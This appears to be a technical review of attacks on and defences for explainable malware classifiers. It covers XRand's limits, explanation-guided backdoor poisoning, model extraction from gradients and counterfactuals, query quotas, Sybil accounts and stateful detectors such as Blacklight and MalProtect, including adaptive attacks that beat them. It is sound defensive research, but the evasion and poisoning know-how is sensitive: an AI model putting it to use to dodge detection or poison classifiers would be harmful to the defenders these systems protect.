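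Nguyen and colleagues also report that XRand keeps explanations faithful. Their erasure test removes the 20% of features that an explanation ranks highest and measures the change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for its verdict. A larger change indicates a more faithful explanation. On 20,000 files, XRand's explanations with budgets of 1 and 10 scored about as well as the original SHAP values.

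The 20% figure comes from work on images. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) erased up to 157 of the 784 pixels in pictures of handwritten digits. For EMBER, 20% is about 470 features. XRand with k = 10 and τ = 50 rearranges only the top 60 features in the summed ranking, and most of those will stay in the top 470 whatever their order. The test therefore removes almost the same features with or without XRand, and its score would barely change even if XRand reversed all 60.

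The LightGBM model makes the test even less sensitive. According to *EMBER* (2018), it has 100 trees with 31 leaves each. A tree with 31 leaves has 30 yes-or-no splits, so the whole model has at most 3,000, and many of them use the same features. Removing 470 features may remove nearly all those that affected a given file's score.

An analyst reads far fewer features. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) treats an expert looking at the top ten as a typical use, and its erasure test records the model's score after removing only the k most relevant features. Sarpong and Commey describe a complementary measure, sufficiency, which keeps only the top features and measures how much of the prediction remains. Running either test with ten features would show how much XRand reduces an explanation's usefulness to an analyst, but nobody appears to have published such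 a result.

Small erasures would also be easier to interpret. As *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports, Hooker and colleagues objected that an input with features removed no longer resembles the training data, so the prediction may change for that reason alone, and they proposed retraining the model after each removal. A program with ten features set to zero is less strange than one with 470 set to zero, which resembles no real program.

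Nguyen and colleagues also show the explanation of one test file before and after XRand. Fewer than ten of the 2,351 features differ, and only slightly, but those could be most of what an analyst reads. XRand rearranges features that favour benign verdicts, so the explanation of a flagged file should mostly keep the strongest signs of malware. The changes matter more to a threat hunter who asks why the scanner passed a malicious file, because the answer lies among the rearranged features. Explanations of some detections would suffer too, because the absence of a benign sign, such as the toy file's missing version information, can be a main reason for flagging a file.

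### What the guarantee covers

XRand's guarantee covers only the ranking in the summed explanation, not the training records, the file being explained or the model's weights. In the toy example, an outsider who knows the averages can still work out four of the six weights exactly. In an EMBER model with k = 10, at least 2,291 of the 2,351 values in each list are the true SHAP values.

Even for the ranking, the guarantee is weaker than the stated budget. Features ranked below 60 never move into the first 60, so an outsider still learns which 60 matter most. The released top ten also leaks information, because a true top-ten feature can appear there only by keeping its own place, which happens about 2% of the time with a budget of 1. A feature from ranks 11 to 60 can land in any of the ten places, so its chance of appearing is 18% to 20%, depending on how the software handles two features drawing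 the same replacement. An outsider who knows the scheme can therefore infer that most of the released top ten are not the real top ten. The two chances differ by a factor of more than eight, but a total budget of 1 should allow a factor of at most 2.7. The proof does not rule this out because it bounds each feature's draw separately.

Repeated queries reveal no more about the true ranking than one set of swaps allows, because XRand draws its swaps once and reuses them. *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) calls this defense against averaging "memoization".

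*RAPPOR* (2014), which describes an early system of this kind for collecting user statistics, warns that memoization gives full protection only if the true value stays the same or changes in an uncorrelated way. As a vendor retrains a malware classifier, its feature ranking changes gradually. If the vendor draws new swaps for each version, an outsider can collect several independent draws from nearly the same ranking, and the privacy budgets add up. If the vendor instead keeps the old swaps, a feature that has newly become important may have no protection.

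### Attackers who don't need the explanation

An attacker can also compute SHAP values without the vendor's help, and Severi and colleagues tested this before XRand existed. They designed a trigger with SHAP values from a neural network and used it against LightGBM. Poisoning 1% of the training files reduced accuracy on malware carrying the trigger by about 82.3%. In another test, the attacker trained a substitute model on 20% of the training data, and the result differed by about 4% from that of an attack that used all of it.

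Severi and colleagues also tested an attacker who could change only the 17 EMBER features that their tool could alter in working programs. When this attacker estimated SHAP values using only the target's answers to queries, the poisoned model caught just 44.62% of the marked malware. They call this attack slightly weaker than one with direct access to the model. XRand does not change the target's answers to queries. However, all these attackers needed to know which features the classifier uses.

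With so few usable features, the ranking that XRand hides matters less. Severi and colleagues' restricted triggers used all 17, so the attacker didn't need a ranking to choose among them. SHAP values could still help the attacker decide what value to give each feature, but newer experiments suggest that they offer limited help. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, attacked LightGBM models trained on the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024, using 19 features. They worked with lists of features and did not build actual programs. Triggers with values chosen for rarity alone succeeded 99.14% of the time, compared with 99.04% when the choice relied partly on SHAP values. The choice of benign files to mark mattered far more. When the researchers marked random ones, success fell to about 15% for both kinds of trigger.

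Explanations did seem to help the attack stay hidden. An automatic filter that looks for unusual training files found every poisoned file in both of those versions. It found only 10.34% of them in a SHAP-guided version designed to blend in, which still succeeded 98.85% of the time. The closest equivalent without SHAP values succeeded 92.73% of the time, and the filter found 29.09% of its poisoned files. Withholding or scrambling explanations might therefore make poisoned files somewhat easier to find, but judging by these results, it would not prevent the backdoor.

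There appears to be no independent test of XRand and no published attack designed against it. *XSub* (2024), which presents an attack that uses explanations to fool classifiers, describes XRand as mitigating explanation-guided backdoors. Oksuz and colleagues are more cautious and note that XRand's published evaluation covers only backdoors, so its effect on model extraction, membership inference and input reconstruction is unknown. Its effect on evasion is also untested, though it has no direct effect on an attacker who changes a file, resubmits it and reads the verdict.

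## Limits on how many queries an outsider can make

An attacker who repeatedly changes a file, resubmits it and reads the verdict can do without explanations but has to make many queries. Copying a model also takes many queries. Scanning services slow both attacks by capping the number of requests each account can make. How well this works depends on what each answer reveals and how many accounts the attacker controls.

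### How services ration requests

Other software uses a scanning service through its application programming interface (API). VirusTotal's *Public vs Premium API* limits free accounts to 4 requests a minute and 500 a day. Free users may not build the API into commercial products or register extra accounts to get round the limits. Paying customers choose their own rate and get more information in each response, such as the countries from which people submitted a file.

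OPSWAT sets the limits for its scanning service, MetaDefender Cloud, by subscription. The table also includes two Palo Alto Networks services: WildFire, which analyses suspicious files (*WildFire API Limits*), and Threat Vault, a database of known threats (*Threat Vault Access Limits*).

| Service | Account | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Free | 4 requests a minute, 500 a day |
| VirusTotal | Paid | Depends on the contract |
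| MetaDefender Cloud | Free | 9 requests an hour, 45 scans a day |
| MetaDefender Cloud | Standard, professional, enterprise | 75, 150, and 500 or more requests a minute |
| WildFire | Standard subscription | 150 uploads and 1,050 report queries a day |
| Threat Vault | Included with certain subscriptions | 200 requests a minute, 2,000 in 24 hours |

How a service counts requests also affects how many an outsider can make in a short time. According to VirusTotal's *How consumption quotas are handled*, daily counts reset at midnight UTC, so a free user who starts about two hours before midnight can make 1,000 requests in just over four hours. Threat Vault uses a sliding window, in which each request stops counting 24 hours after the user made it, so users can't get extra requests by timing them around a reset.

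VirusTotal's *Understanding Consumption* explains that one call usually counts as one request, however much it returns. Uploading a file that VirusTotal has never seen doesn't count toward the daily cap, and in the current version of the API, neither does fetching its report. This encourages people to contribute samples. But an attacker who tests altered malware sends only new files, so the cap hardly affects the kind of probing that vendors most want to limit. The attacker does risk exposing the files, because VirusTotal's paying customers can download them.

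### Why a cap on requests is not a cap on information

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) calculates how many queries an attacker saves when a service returns gradients. A gradient has one number for each of the model's d inputs, and a single gradient is enough to reconstruct a linear model.

Milli and colleagues also studied a small neural network with h hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if the sum is positive. Otherwise the unit is off and contributes nothing. The gradient changes only when a unit switches on or off, and it changes by that unit's weights, scaled by how strongly the unit affects the output. Comparing the gradients on either side of a switch therefore reveals d numbers at once, apart from their common sign, which takes a few more requests to determine. They proved that the whole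 network can be recovered with on the order of h log h requests, provided that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'. If the service returns only the model's output, each answer supplies a single number, and the attacker needs at least on the order of d × h requests.

For a network with 100 hidden units and EMBER2024's 2,568 features, h log h is about 460 and d × h is 256,800. At VirusTotal's free rate, 460 requests take under two hours and 256,800 take 514 days. The formula leaves out constant factors, which could raise the 460 requests about tenfold, to 4,600, which would take roughly nine days.

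The experiments used images and a simpler method, which trains a copy to match both the target's predictions and its gradients. The table converts the results into the time needed at VirusTotal's free query rate.

| Target model | Requests with gradients | Requests with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, handwritten digits | 1 (seconds) | 784 (two days) |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 (2.5 minutes) | 1,000 (two days) |
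| Convolutional network, photographs | 100 (25 minutes) | 10,000 (20 days) |

The reduction in queries was smaller for larger networks, at about tenfold. It was greater when the attacker had no suitable images and sent random noise instead. With noise queries on handwritten digits, a copy made from ten gradients was 84% accurate, compared with 71% for one made from 10,000 predictions. No security product mentioned so far returns raw gradients, but the same reasoning applies to any answer that contains many numbers.

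Withholding explanations raises the number of queries needed to copy a model but doesn't rule out copying. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer ReLU Networks From Queries*, proved that an attacker can approximately learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer from its outputs alone, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

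Counterfactuals can reveal as much as gradients. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) studies linear classifiers whose service always returns the closest input with the opposite verdict. If closeness means straight-line distance, the path from the original input to the counterfactual is perpendicular to the decision boundary. Its direction gives the relative sizes of all the weights and its end point shows where the boundary lies, so an outsider can recover the boundary from one answer.

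If the service measures distance by the sum of the absolute changes, the closest input usually differs in only one feature and reveals much less. The attacker may then need as many as p + 1 counterfactuals for p features. For 2,568 features, that is 2,569 requests, or just over five days at the free rate. A vendor that must offer counterfactuals can gain some protection by choosing this distance measure. The theorems assume that every feature can take any value, which isn't true of yes-or-no traits like the toy scanner's.

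### Query counts with LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals

The reduction in queries is smaller with the explanations that commercial services offer. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) compares its attack with older ones that relied on other details, such as exact confidence values, instead of explanations. Agreement is the share of test cases on which the copy gives the same answer as the original.

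| Target model | Older attack | Autolycus | Agreement of the Autolycus copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower species, decision tree | 246 requests (one hour) | 10 with LIME (2.5 minutes) | 100% |
| Income bracket, logistic regression | 1,485 (three days) | 1,000 with SHAP (two days) | 99.8% |
| Income bracket, decision tree | 18,323 (37 days) | 1,000 with SHAP (two days) | 93.7% |

The older attacks produced exact copies, so the last row compares a partial copy with a perfect one. Autolycus also started with a few real examples of each class, and on the flower data an attacker who had five per class did nearly as well without sending any requests. The attack changed only the three top-ranked features of each input, so a top-k rationale would have been enough for the SHAP version. Magara and colleagues later found that randomly chosen features work about as well, which suggests that SHAP contributed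 little to the attack. Oksuz and colleagues expect query budgets to slow the attack but not to stop it.

Counterfactuals appear to help attackers more. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) reports that 250 requests, about an hour's worth, were enough to make copies that agreed with the original on roughly 90% to 98% of cases across three datasets of personal records. On the income data, a copy trained on 8,059 predictions without counterfactuals agreed on only 81%. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of counterfactuals, because the researchers may have trained the copy made without them poorly. It predicted incomes with 76% accuracy, about what always guessing the lower bracket would achieve. When the attacker knew nothing about the data and sent random records, agreement stayed around 85% even after 1,000 requests.

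Kuppa and Le-Khac attacked neural networks and gradient-boosted trees, the type of model LightGBM builds, in a study on security data, but the 2026 review by Oksuz and colleagues doesn't report how many requests the attacks took. The counts above come from data with far fewer features than a malware detector uses, so a detector would probably take more requests to copy.

Caps are effective against attacks that start with no data. The review cites an attack by Miura and colleagues that generates its own images and uses gradients to improve them. It took 2.5 million requests to reach 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 20 million for an earlier method without gradients. At 500 requests a day, the newer attack would take about 14 years and the earlier one about 110.

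### Charging by the detail returned

A service could count more detailed answers more heavily against a user's quota. If a verdict used one unit and a full attribution used 100, a free user with 500 units a day could get five attributions. Copying the digit classifier would then take two days with either ten gradients or 1,000 predictions.

VirusTotal already does something similar in an older version of its API, where a request for a file's upload history uses one unit of quota for each upload it lists. This is harder to do for explanations because the right amount of quota depends on the model. In the image experiments, a gradient was worth about ten predictions for the largest networks and 784 for the simplest one. If quota were based on the maximum number of bits in an answer, a full attribution of 2,351 features would use as much as about 75,000 verdicts, which would in effect ban it.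 A vendor could attack its own model with and without explanations and use the difference to set the amount.

A daily allowance limits only how fast an outsider learns. To cap how much they learn in total, the vendor would need a lifetime allowance for each version of the model, much like a privacy budget.

### Watching how an account uses its allowance

Some defences examine the kind of queries an account sends as well as their number. An early example is PRADA, which *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes and criticises. PRADA uses the Shapiro-Wilk test to check whether the distances between an account's successive queries follow a bell curve. Ordinary images tend to pass, but an attacker who mixes real images with slightly altered copies produces an unnatural pattern, which triggers an alarm.

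PRADA fails when the attacker sends ordinary images unrelated to the classifier's task. Mei and colleagues simulated attackers who copied a digit classifier using pictures of clothing, and a classifier of ten kinds of object using pictures of a hundred other kinds. The distances between these attackers' queries looked almost as natural as those between honest users' queries.

The D-ADD defence compares an account's recent queries with the model's training data. For each class, it stores the average and spread of the training examples' internal representations, the numbers the network computes just before it decides. It then computes the same statistics for the account's latest queries. If the two sets of statistics differ too much, the service starts giving the account random answers. D-ADD requires no extra training and works even when the service returns only a label.

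D-ADD assumes that honest users' queries resemble the training data more than attackers' queries do. Mei and colleagues argue that somebody with plenty of similar data could train a good model without stealing one. This makes sense for a competitor who wants a working classifier, but a malware author wants to know the mistakes of one particular detector and already has realistic malware to send. Honest users' queries may also look unusual, since the analysts who submit the strangest files are often threat hunters. Penalizing suspicious queries with random answers could tell a hospital that a malicious file is clean, so a scanner would need a milder penalty, such as withholding explanations.

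*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) protects graph neural networks, which make predictions about items in a network, such as people linked by friendships. Because an attacker must explore widely to copy a whole model, ADAGE divides the training network into communities of closely connected items and records which communities each account's queries come nearest to. The more communities an account has covered, the more noise the service adds to its answers. In tests on six datasets, with four types of model and three kinds of adaptive attacker, ADAGE prevented useful copies while preserving accuracy for users with narrower needs.

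A malware vendor could adapt the idea by grouping files into families and counting how many families each account asks about. An ordinary company would encounter only a few, but a research team that studies all malware would look like an attacker because it would ask about many. Xu and colleagues also assume that each user has one account that the service can track.

### How attackers get around limits

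Sybil accounts, many accounts run by one attacker, undermine both kinds of defence. The decision tree that took 18,323 requests would occupy one free account for 37 days, but 37 accounts could finish in a day. Each account would also cover only a small part of the model's input space, so ADAGE would add less noise. VirusTotal's rule against multiple accounts helps only if the service can tell who is behind them. Its paid plans partly address the problem by giving each customer's group one shared quota, so adding users doesn't add requests.

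Some attacks use too few queries to stand out. Aïvodji and colleagues chose all their queries in advance, so there was no sequence of gradual changes to detect. They argue that monitoring would struggle to separate 250 such queries from ordinary use, and that an attacker could still split them among several accounts. The average SOC receives 3,832 alerts a day, so it could easily look up more than 250 files in a morning.

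Limits also don't apply to products that run on the attacker's own machine, as Cylance's antivirus software did. Palo Alto Networks sets no daily limits on API uploads or queries to the WildFire appliance, which a customer runs on its own premises.

Malware authors can also use private scanners, which run many antivirus products and promise not to report the files to the vendors. Dutch police described AVCheck as one of the largest such services. Its customers could learn which products detected a file without using up any vendor's quota or leaving a query in its logs. In May 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that it had worked with Dutch and Finnish authorities to seize domains used for such testing and for disguising malware. Court documents linked the services to ransomware groups. Seizing such a service disrupts its customers, but a replacement can run ordinary copies of the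 same products.

### The cost to legitimate heavy users

Honest customers often need more requests than attackers do. An average SOC that looked up one file per alert would need the daily requests of nearly eight free VirusTotal accounts, or the daily report queries of almost four standard WildFire subscriptions. An attacker has to make the requests for an extraction only once, so a cap low enough to prevent a 1,000-request attack would make the service nearly useless to a SOC.

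Automation uses up quotas quickly too. Since February 2023, files that Proofpoint's integration sends through the WildFire API have counted towards the customer's daily limit. If a team shares a quota, one badly written script can leave everyone without lookups until midnight.

Large companies can pay for a higher limit, but this is harder for small ones. VirusTotal's cheapest paid plan, for small teams, starts at $5,000 a year for a low volume of API requests, and its standard plans exclude security vendors that don't contribute a detection engine (VirusTotal, 2025). According to VirusTotal's *API Overview*, people can also get a higher rate by supplying it with material, for example by running honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract malware. This lets volunteers avoid the fee, and a history of useful contributions is harder for a Sybil account to fake than an email address.

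Charging more units for more detailed explanations would shift the burden to threat hunters, who need full attributions most. At 100 units each, 50 attributions a day would use ten times the free allowance, while a tier 1 analyst who reads only categories would barely notice. A vendor could give verified hunters a larger allowance, but an attacker who passed the same checks would get it too.

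## Detecting probing from the history of queries

Stateful detection examines how queries relate to one another, which a quota does not do. An attacker trying to get a malicious file past a scanner usually sends many versions of it, whereas most users send files that have little in common. A service that stores earlier queries can look for this difference.

### The common design

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe the parts that nearly all these defences share. They sit in front of the classifier and handle each query in four steps:

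1. A feature extractor turns the query into a compact form.
2. A similarity test measures how close this form is to those of past queries.
3. A query store, which has limited room, adds the new query to its history.
4. If the query is too close to an earlier one, which they call a collision, the service rejects it or bans the account. Otherwise the classifier answers as usual.

### From one account to one shared store

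The first defence of this kind protected image classifiers. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, kept a separate query history for each account. They trained a neural network to reduce each picture to 256 numbers that stay nearly the same when the picture is slightly rotated or brightened. Comparing raw pixels would work less well, because a small rotation changes most of them. Storing the 256 numbers instead of the picture also takes less space and keeps less of the customer's data.

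For each new query, the service averages the distance to the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account. If the average falls below a threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack and can ban the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures would trigger it. Comparing with more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false-alarm rate, but the service cannot raise an alarm until the account has sent that many queries. They chose 50 because the benefit levelled off there.

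The two attacks tested still succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 288 detections and the other 6,377. If the attacker loses an account with each detection, the attack becomes expensive. Attackers who disguised each query by altering the picture still triggered at least a hundred detections.

That protection depends on accounts being hard to get. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers have plenty of Sybil accounts. It also reports that the earlier method, which clears its history after each detection, caught fewer than 2% of the queries in an attack. Attackers who kept querying succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Attacks have also become more efficient. Feng and colleagues found two attacks that needed only two or three accounts on average.

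Blacklight puts everyone's queries in one store, so changing accounts gains the attacker nothing. A shared store has to be fast, however, and comparing one full-size picture with a million others took 23 minutes on a server. Blacklight therefore replaces each picture with a fingerprint made of hashes, which are short codes that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original data:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
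2. It slides a window along the picture and hashes the contents at each position, mixing in a secret random value. A small colour picture with 3,072 values gives 3,053 hashes.
3. It sorts the hashes by number and keeps the top 50.
4. It rejects the query if more than a set share of the 50, half by default, match the fingerprint of any earlier query.

Two nearly identical pictures share most windows, so their fingerprints overlap. The secret value keeps an attacker from predicting which windows the fingerprint will include. Blacklight needs no trained similarity network, which would be hard to build for large pictures. It detected four of the five attacks tested within about six queries and reduced their success to zero, even when the attacker kept trying. The operator can empty the store and change the secret value once a day.

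Li and colleagues considered three responses to a detected query. Banning the account seriously harms an honest user who was wrongly flagged, and it hardly hurts an attacker with spare accounts. Misleading answers take extra computation, and the service might still give the attacker some true ones by mistake. They chose to reject the query, because a false alarm then denies an honest user only one answer.

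### Why malware differs from images

An attack on an image classifier usually makes tiny changes to many pixels. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) explains why this does not carry over to malware detectors, whose features are often yes-or-no facts, such as whether a program calls a particular Windows function. Attackers therefore copy parts of harmless programs into their malware, for example as code that never runs. They can add many parts at once without breaking the program, so two versions of the same malware may differ in a large number of features, whereas a picture altered that heavily would no longer look like the original.

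Each change to a yes-or-no feature moves the verdict further than a tiny change to a pixel does. In most of the tests, attacks succeeded with 100 or fewer queries, so a defence has fewer queries in which to detect them.

Legitimate queries can also look suspicious. A software company that scans every build before release sends a long series of nearly identical programs. When a popular program gets an update, thousands of customers may submit slightly different versions to the same store. A scanner can reuse its stored verdict for an exact repeat, but it has to examine a build that differs by a few bytes.

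### MalProtect's indicators

MalProtect keeps the last 10,000 queries from all users and calculates six scores for each new file.

| Indicator | What it measures | What counts as normal | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of features that differ from the most similar stored file | Average difference between training files | Small step-by-step changes |
| 2 | Largest number of features shared with any stored file | Average number shared by training files | Malware hidden among added features |
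| 3A | Number of features present | Average in the training files | Features added in bulk |
| 3B | Number of features present | Recent queries | Features added in bulk |
| 4A | Autoencoder error | Largest error on the training files | Unusual combinations of features |
| 4B | Autoencoder error | Recent queries | Unusual combinations of features |

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress and then rebuild its input. It makes larger errors on inputs unlike its training data. For 3B and 4B, the cut-off is the average of the recent queries plus three standard deviations.

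Indicator 2 covers a weakness in indicator 1. Suppose two training files differ in 40 features and share 10 on average. If an attacker changes four features of a malware file and resubmits it, indicator 1 gives (40 − 4) / 40 = 0.9, which is a strong warning. If the attacker adds 60 harmless features instead, the score drops to (40 − 60) / 40 = −0.5. But the malware still needs its original features to work, so both versions share them. If there are 30, indicator 2 gives (30 − 10) / 10 = 2.0.

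A decision model then turns the six scores into one judgment. Rashid and Such tried a logistic regression, which is a simple weighted sum, and a small neural network. They trained both on more than 1,000 examples from simulated traffic, each labelled as attack or no attack. When the model detects an attack, the service answers "malware", as if the classifier had reached that verdict, instead of showing the user a rejection.

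The MalProtect paper also uses SHAP to rank the indicators by influence. Indicator 4A ranked highest with both decision models on all three datasets, while the similarity indicators had less influence. The paper notes that a capable attacker could use this ranking to evade MalProtect, so explanations of the defence need as much protection as explanations of the classifier.

### Tests on Android and Windows malware

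Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on two collections of Android apps, AndroZoo and Drebin, and one Windows collection, SLEIPNIR. They put MalProtect in front of six classifiers that already had other defences. The table shows average evasion rates for an attacker who has the classifier's training data but does not know about MalProtect.

| Defence | AndroZoo | SLEIPNIR | Drebin |
|---|---|---|---|
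| No query history (peak) | 84% | 94% | 91% |
| Simple distance rule | 57.5% | 43.8% | 71.3% |
| PRADA | 46.9% | 19.3% | 62% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 37.5% | 50.3% | 69.9% |
| MalProtect (better version) | 13% | 5% | 6% |

MalProtect detected attacks after two to six queries. Against attackers who saw only verdicts, it cut evasion by as much as 84%, 96% and 98% on the three datasets. The comparison with older methods is a little unfair because those were designed for images. One of them, for example, had to run without its neural network.

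Rashid and Such report that MalProtect raised false alarms about as rarely as the classifier did alone, whereas PRADA had a high false-alarm rate on nearly all the datasets. Adversarial files made up between 10% and 90% of the queries in this test, probably a much larger share than a real scanner receives. The harmless files came from a general test set, so the test did not measure how MalProtect would treat a developer's nearly identical builds. Indicators 1 and 2 would both mark those builds as suspicious, and the outcome would depend on how much weight the decision model gives the other four.

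MalProtect was also tested against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. This attacker changes fewer features at a time, and removes features as well as adding them, so that each query looks normal and differs from the others. Evasion did not rise significantly, and it sometimes fell because the attacker had removed features that made the file look harmless. The same attack evaded the older defences 62% to 73% of the time. The test covered only the Android data, because the Windows features allow additions but not removals. The attack also followed a fixed plan, so an attacker who learned from the service's answers might do better.

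All these attacks changed lists of features and did not build programs. Rashid and Such reversed any change they judged would break the malware, and they cite earlier work in which over 60% of examples made this way ran as expected. Some of the recorded evasions may therefore correspond to malware that would not work. Editing a real file can also change features the attacker did not mean to touch, which could make detection easier or harder.

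The size of the store also limits detection. At a million queries a day, 10,000 queries cover about 14 minutes, so an attacker could space out queries so that earlier ones have left the store. Rashid and Such acknowledge this but consider it less practical, because the attacker would have to know the store's size and wait. Checking a file against 10,000 queries took up to 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, and the time grows in proportion to the store's size. Without faster methods, checking against a day's million queries could take up to a minute per file.

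### Rejections that give the test away

Feng and colleagues attacked four defences, including one for malware.

| Defence | Feature extractor | Store | Similarity test | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' method | Neural network | One per account | Average distance to 50 nearest queries | Ban the account |
| Blacklight | Hashes of image segments | One for everyone | Overlap with the closest query | Reject |
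| PIHA | Hash of an image's visual content | One for everyone | Distance to the closest query | Reject |
| IIoT-SDA | Neural network that reads a program's bytes | One per account | Average distance to 11 nearest queries | Reject |

The attack success rate against the strongest of these defences rose from close to 0% to almost 100%. For each of the four, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

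The defences failed because the service's decision to reject or answer each query revealed whether that query was too similar to an earlier one. An attacker can use this to learn how strict the similarity test is without knowing which defence is in place. Keeping the hash function secret does not help, since the attacker only needs to know which queries get through.

IIoT-SDA, which protects industrial devices from malware, lost to one unmodified attack 91% of the time. With adaptation, five of the six attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time, while the sixth reached 30%. IIoT-SDA arranges a program's bytes in a grid, and the attacks altered this grid much as they would alter a picture. The altered programs would not necessarily run, so the result is better evidence about the similarity test than about working malware.

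Making the defences stricter did not stop the attacks. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary pictures, and every attack tested still succeeded more than 63% of the time. For an average SOC that looked up one file per alert, the same rates would mean about 34 wrongly rejected files a day instead of 8. When Blacklight was combined with PIHA, attacks still succeeded 63% to 95% of the time. The extra queries usually cost the attacker less than a dollar at commercial prices, and about $18 in the most expensive case.

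### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

A looser similarity test catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) studies how far a defence can avoid this trade-off.

They start with a simple defence that rounds each of the d numbers in a query to the nearest whole number. It flags the query if the rounded list is identical to an earlier one. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to every number, and the query escapes if at least one of them rounds differently. Their printed formula uses the chance that all the numbers round differently, which makes the limit on detection correct but far too generous. Using the chance that at least one does, the same argument gives

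D ≤ 1 − (1 − pᵈ) × (1 − F), with p = 2Φ(0.5/β) − 1

D is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and p is the chance that one number still rounds to the same value. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If β is 0.25, p is about 0.95. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the defence can catch at most 63% of attack queries that have 10 numbers, and about 1% of those that have 100. Defences therefore have to look for approximate matches, which honest queries can also produce.

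For a defence that flags any query within some distance of an earlier one, Hooda and colleagues derive a more general limit:

D ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − F) )

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the attacker's change, M is the average distance between honest queries, and K_U / K_L measures how unevenly the feature extractor stretches distances. Detection becomes difficult when the attacker's changes are about as large as the differences between honest queries.

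The false-alarm rate has little effect in this formula when it is small. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% moves the limit on the size of the change by less than 1%. The trade-off is clearer in the experiments, where both Blacklight and PIHA, on samples of a million ordinary images, could detect more attacks only by raising more false alarms. The trade-off got worse as the attacker added more noise.

The formulas assume random noise on continuous values, so they don't apply exactly to yes-or-no malware features. The same reasoning still suggests that probing is hard to detect with malware, because developers' builds bring honest queries closer together and attackers can spread theirs apart by adding code.

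### Misleading the attacker

If rejections help the attacker, a service could give a false answer instead. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) tested this on images, using a defence that returns the second most likely class when it suspects an attack. They tuned both the attacks and the defence with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. The table shows how often two attacks succeeded on the CIFAR-10 images. BAGS searches at random, while HSJA estimates the direction of the decision boundary. All the defences, including Blacklight, silently gave false answers.

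| Attacker | Defence | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified attack | Blacklight | 0% | 15% |
| Feng and colleagues' attack | Blacklight | 1% | 50% |
| Attack that learns | Blacklight | 98% | 78% |
| Attack that learns | Defence that learns (worst case) | 5% | 23% |
| Feng and colleagues' attack | Defence trained earlier against other attacks | 0% | 50% |
| Feng and colleagues' attack | The same defence after retraining | 0% | 5% |

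Removing the rejections weakened the attack that relied on them, but an attacker who learned from ordinary answers still beat Blacklight most of the time. The defence that also learned did much better, holding attack success to between 1% and 36% in its worst case across all the image tests, with almost no loss of accuracy on honest queries. The last two rows show that such a defence may need retraining when a new attack appears. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues assume that only one attack happens at a time and leave malware to future work.

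Their method would need changes before a scanner could use it. With only two classes, the second most likely answer for a file that the classifier recognises as malware is "harmless", which is the answer the attacker wants. Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to random answers, and add that an attacker could recognise them by studying how the answers vary. MalProtect avoids false "harmless" verdicts by always answering "malware" when it detects an attack.

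### Watching how the scores change

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the classifier's scores to tell attacks from harmless series of similar queries. Pictures from a fixed security camera look alike, but their scores should vary over time without a pattern. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift in one direction.

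Their defence first groups similar queries, using a randomised version of Blacklight's approach. When a group has at least 15 queries, the defence applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether values in a series are related to earlier ones, and flags the group only if they are. In the experiments, Blacklight flagged 196 of 200 series of camera pictures as attacks, whereas the new method flagged none.

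In tests on mixed traffic, Lee and colleagues report that their new defence had an average false-positive rate of 0.06 on large photographs, compared with 0.42 for Blacklight. Tuning Blacklight removed its false positives but cut its detection rate from 0.91 to 0.54. The new defence's similarity step also withstood the adaptive attack that had beaten Blacklight, though that attack was not designed to disguise the pattern in the scores.

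This could help a malware scanner deal with a developer's nearly identical builds, but the method has only been tested on images. Successive builds may also have related scores, since each one develops from the last. A developer whose program triggers a false alarm presents a harder problem, because they may change the program and resubmit it until the warning disappears, and the scores would then drift towards "harmless" just as an attacker's do.

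### Requests for explanations

These defences look for attempts to change a verdict, and it is unclear whether any scanning service also tracks requests for explanations. Tracking them would need a different test because, as Milli and colleagues showed, ten gradients can be enough to copy a simple model. A defence that waits for 15 or 50 similar queries might never notice such an attack, since it can take fewer queries and they may not resemble one another.

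A service could instead record what its explanations have revealed. It might count the different features it has named to each account, or to all accounts together in case one attacker controls several. But the count would rise quickly for threat hunters too.

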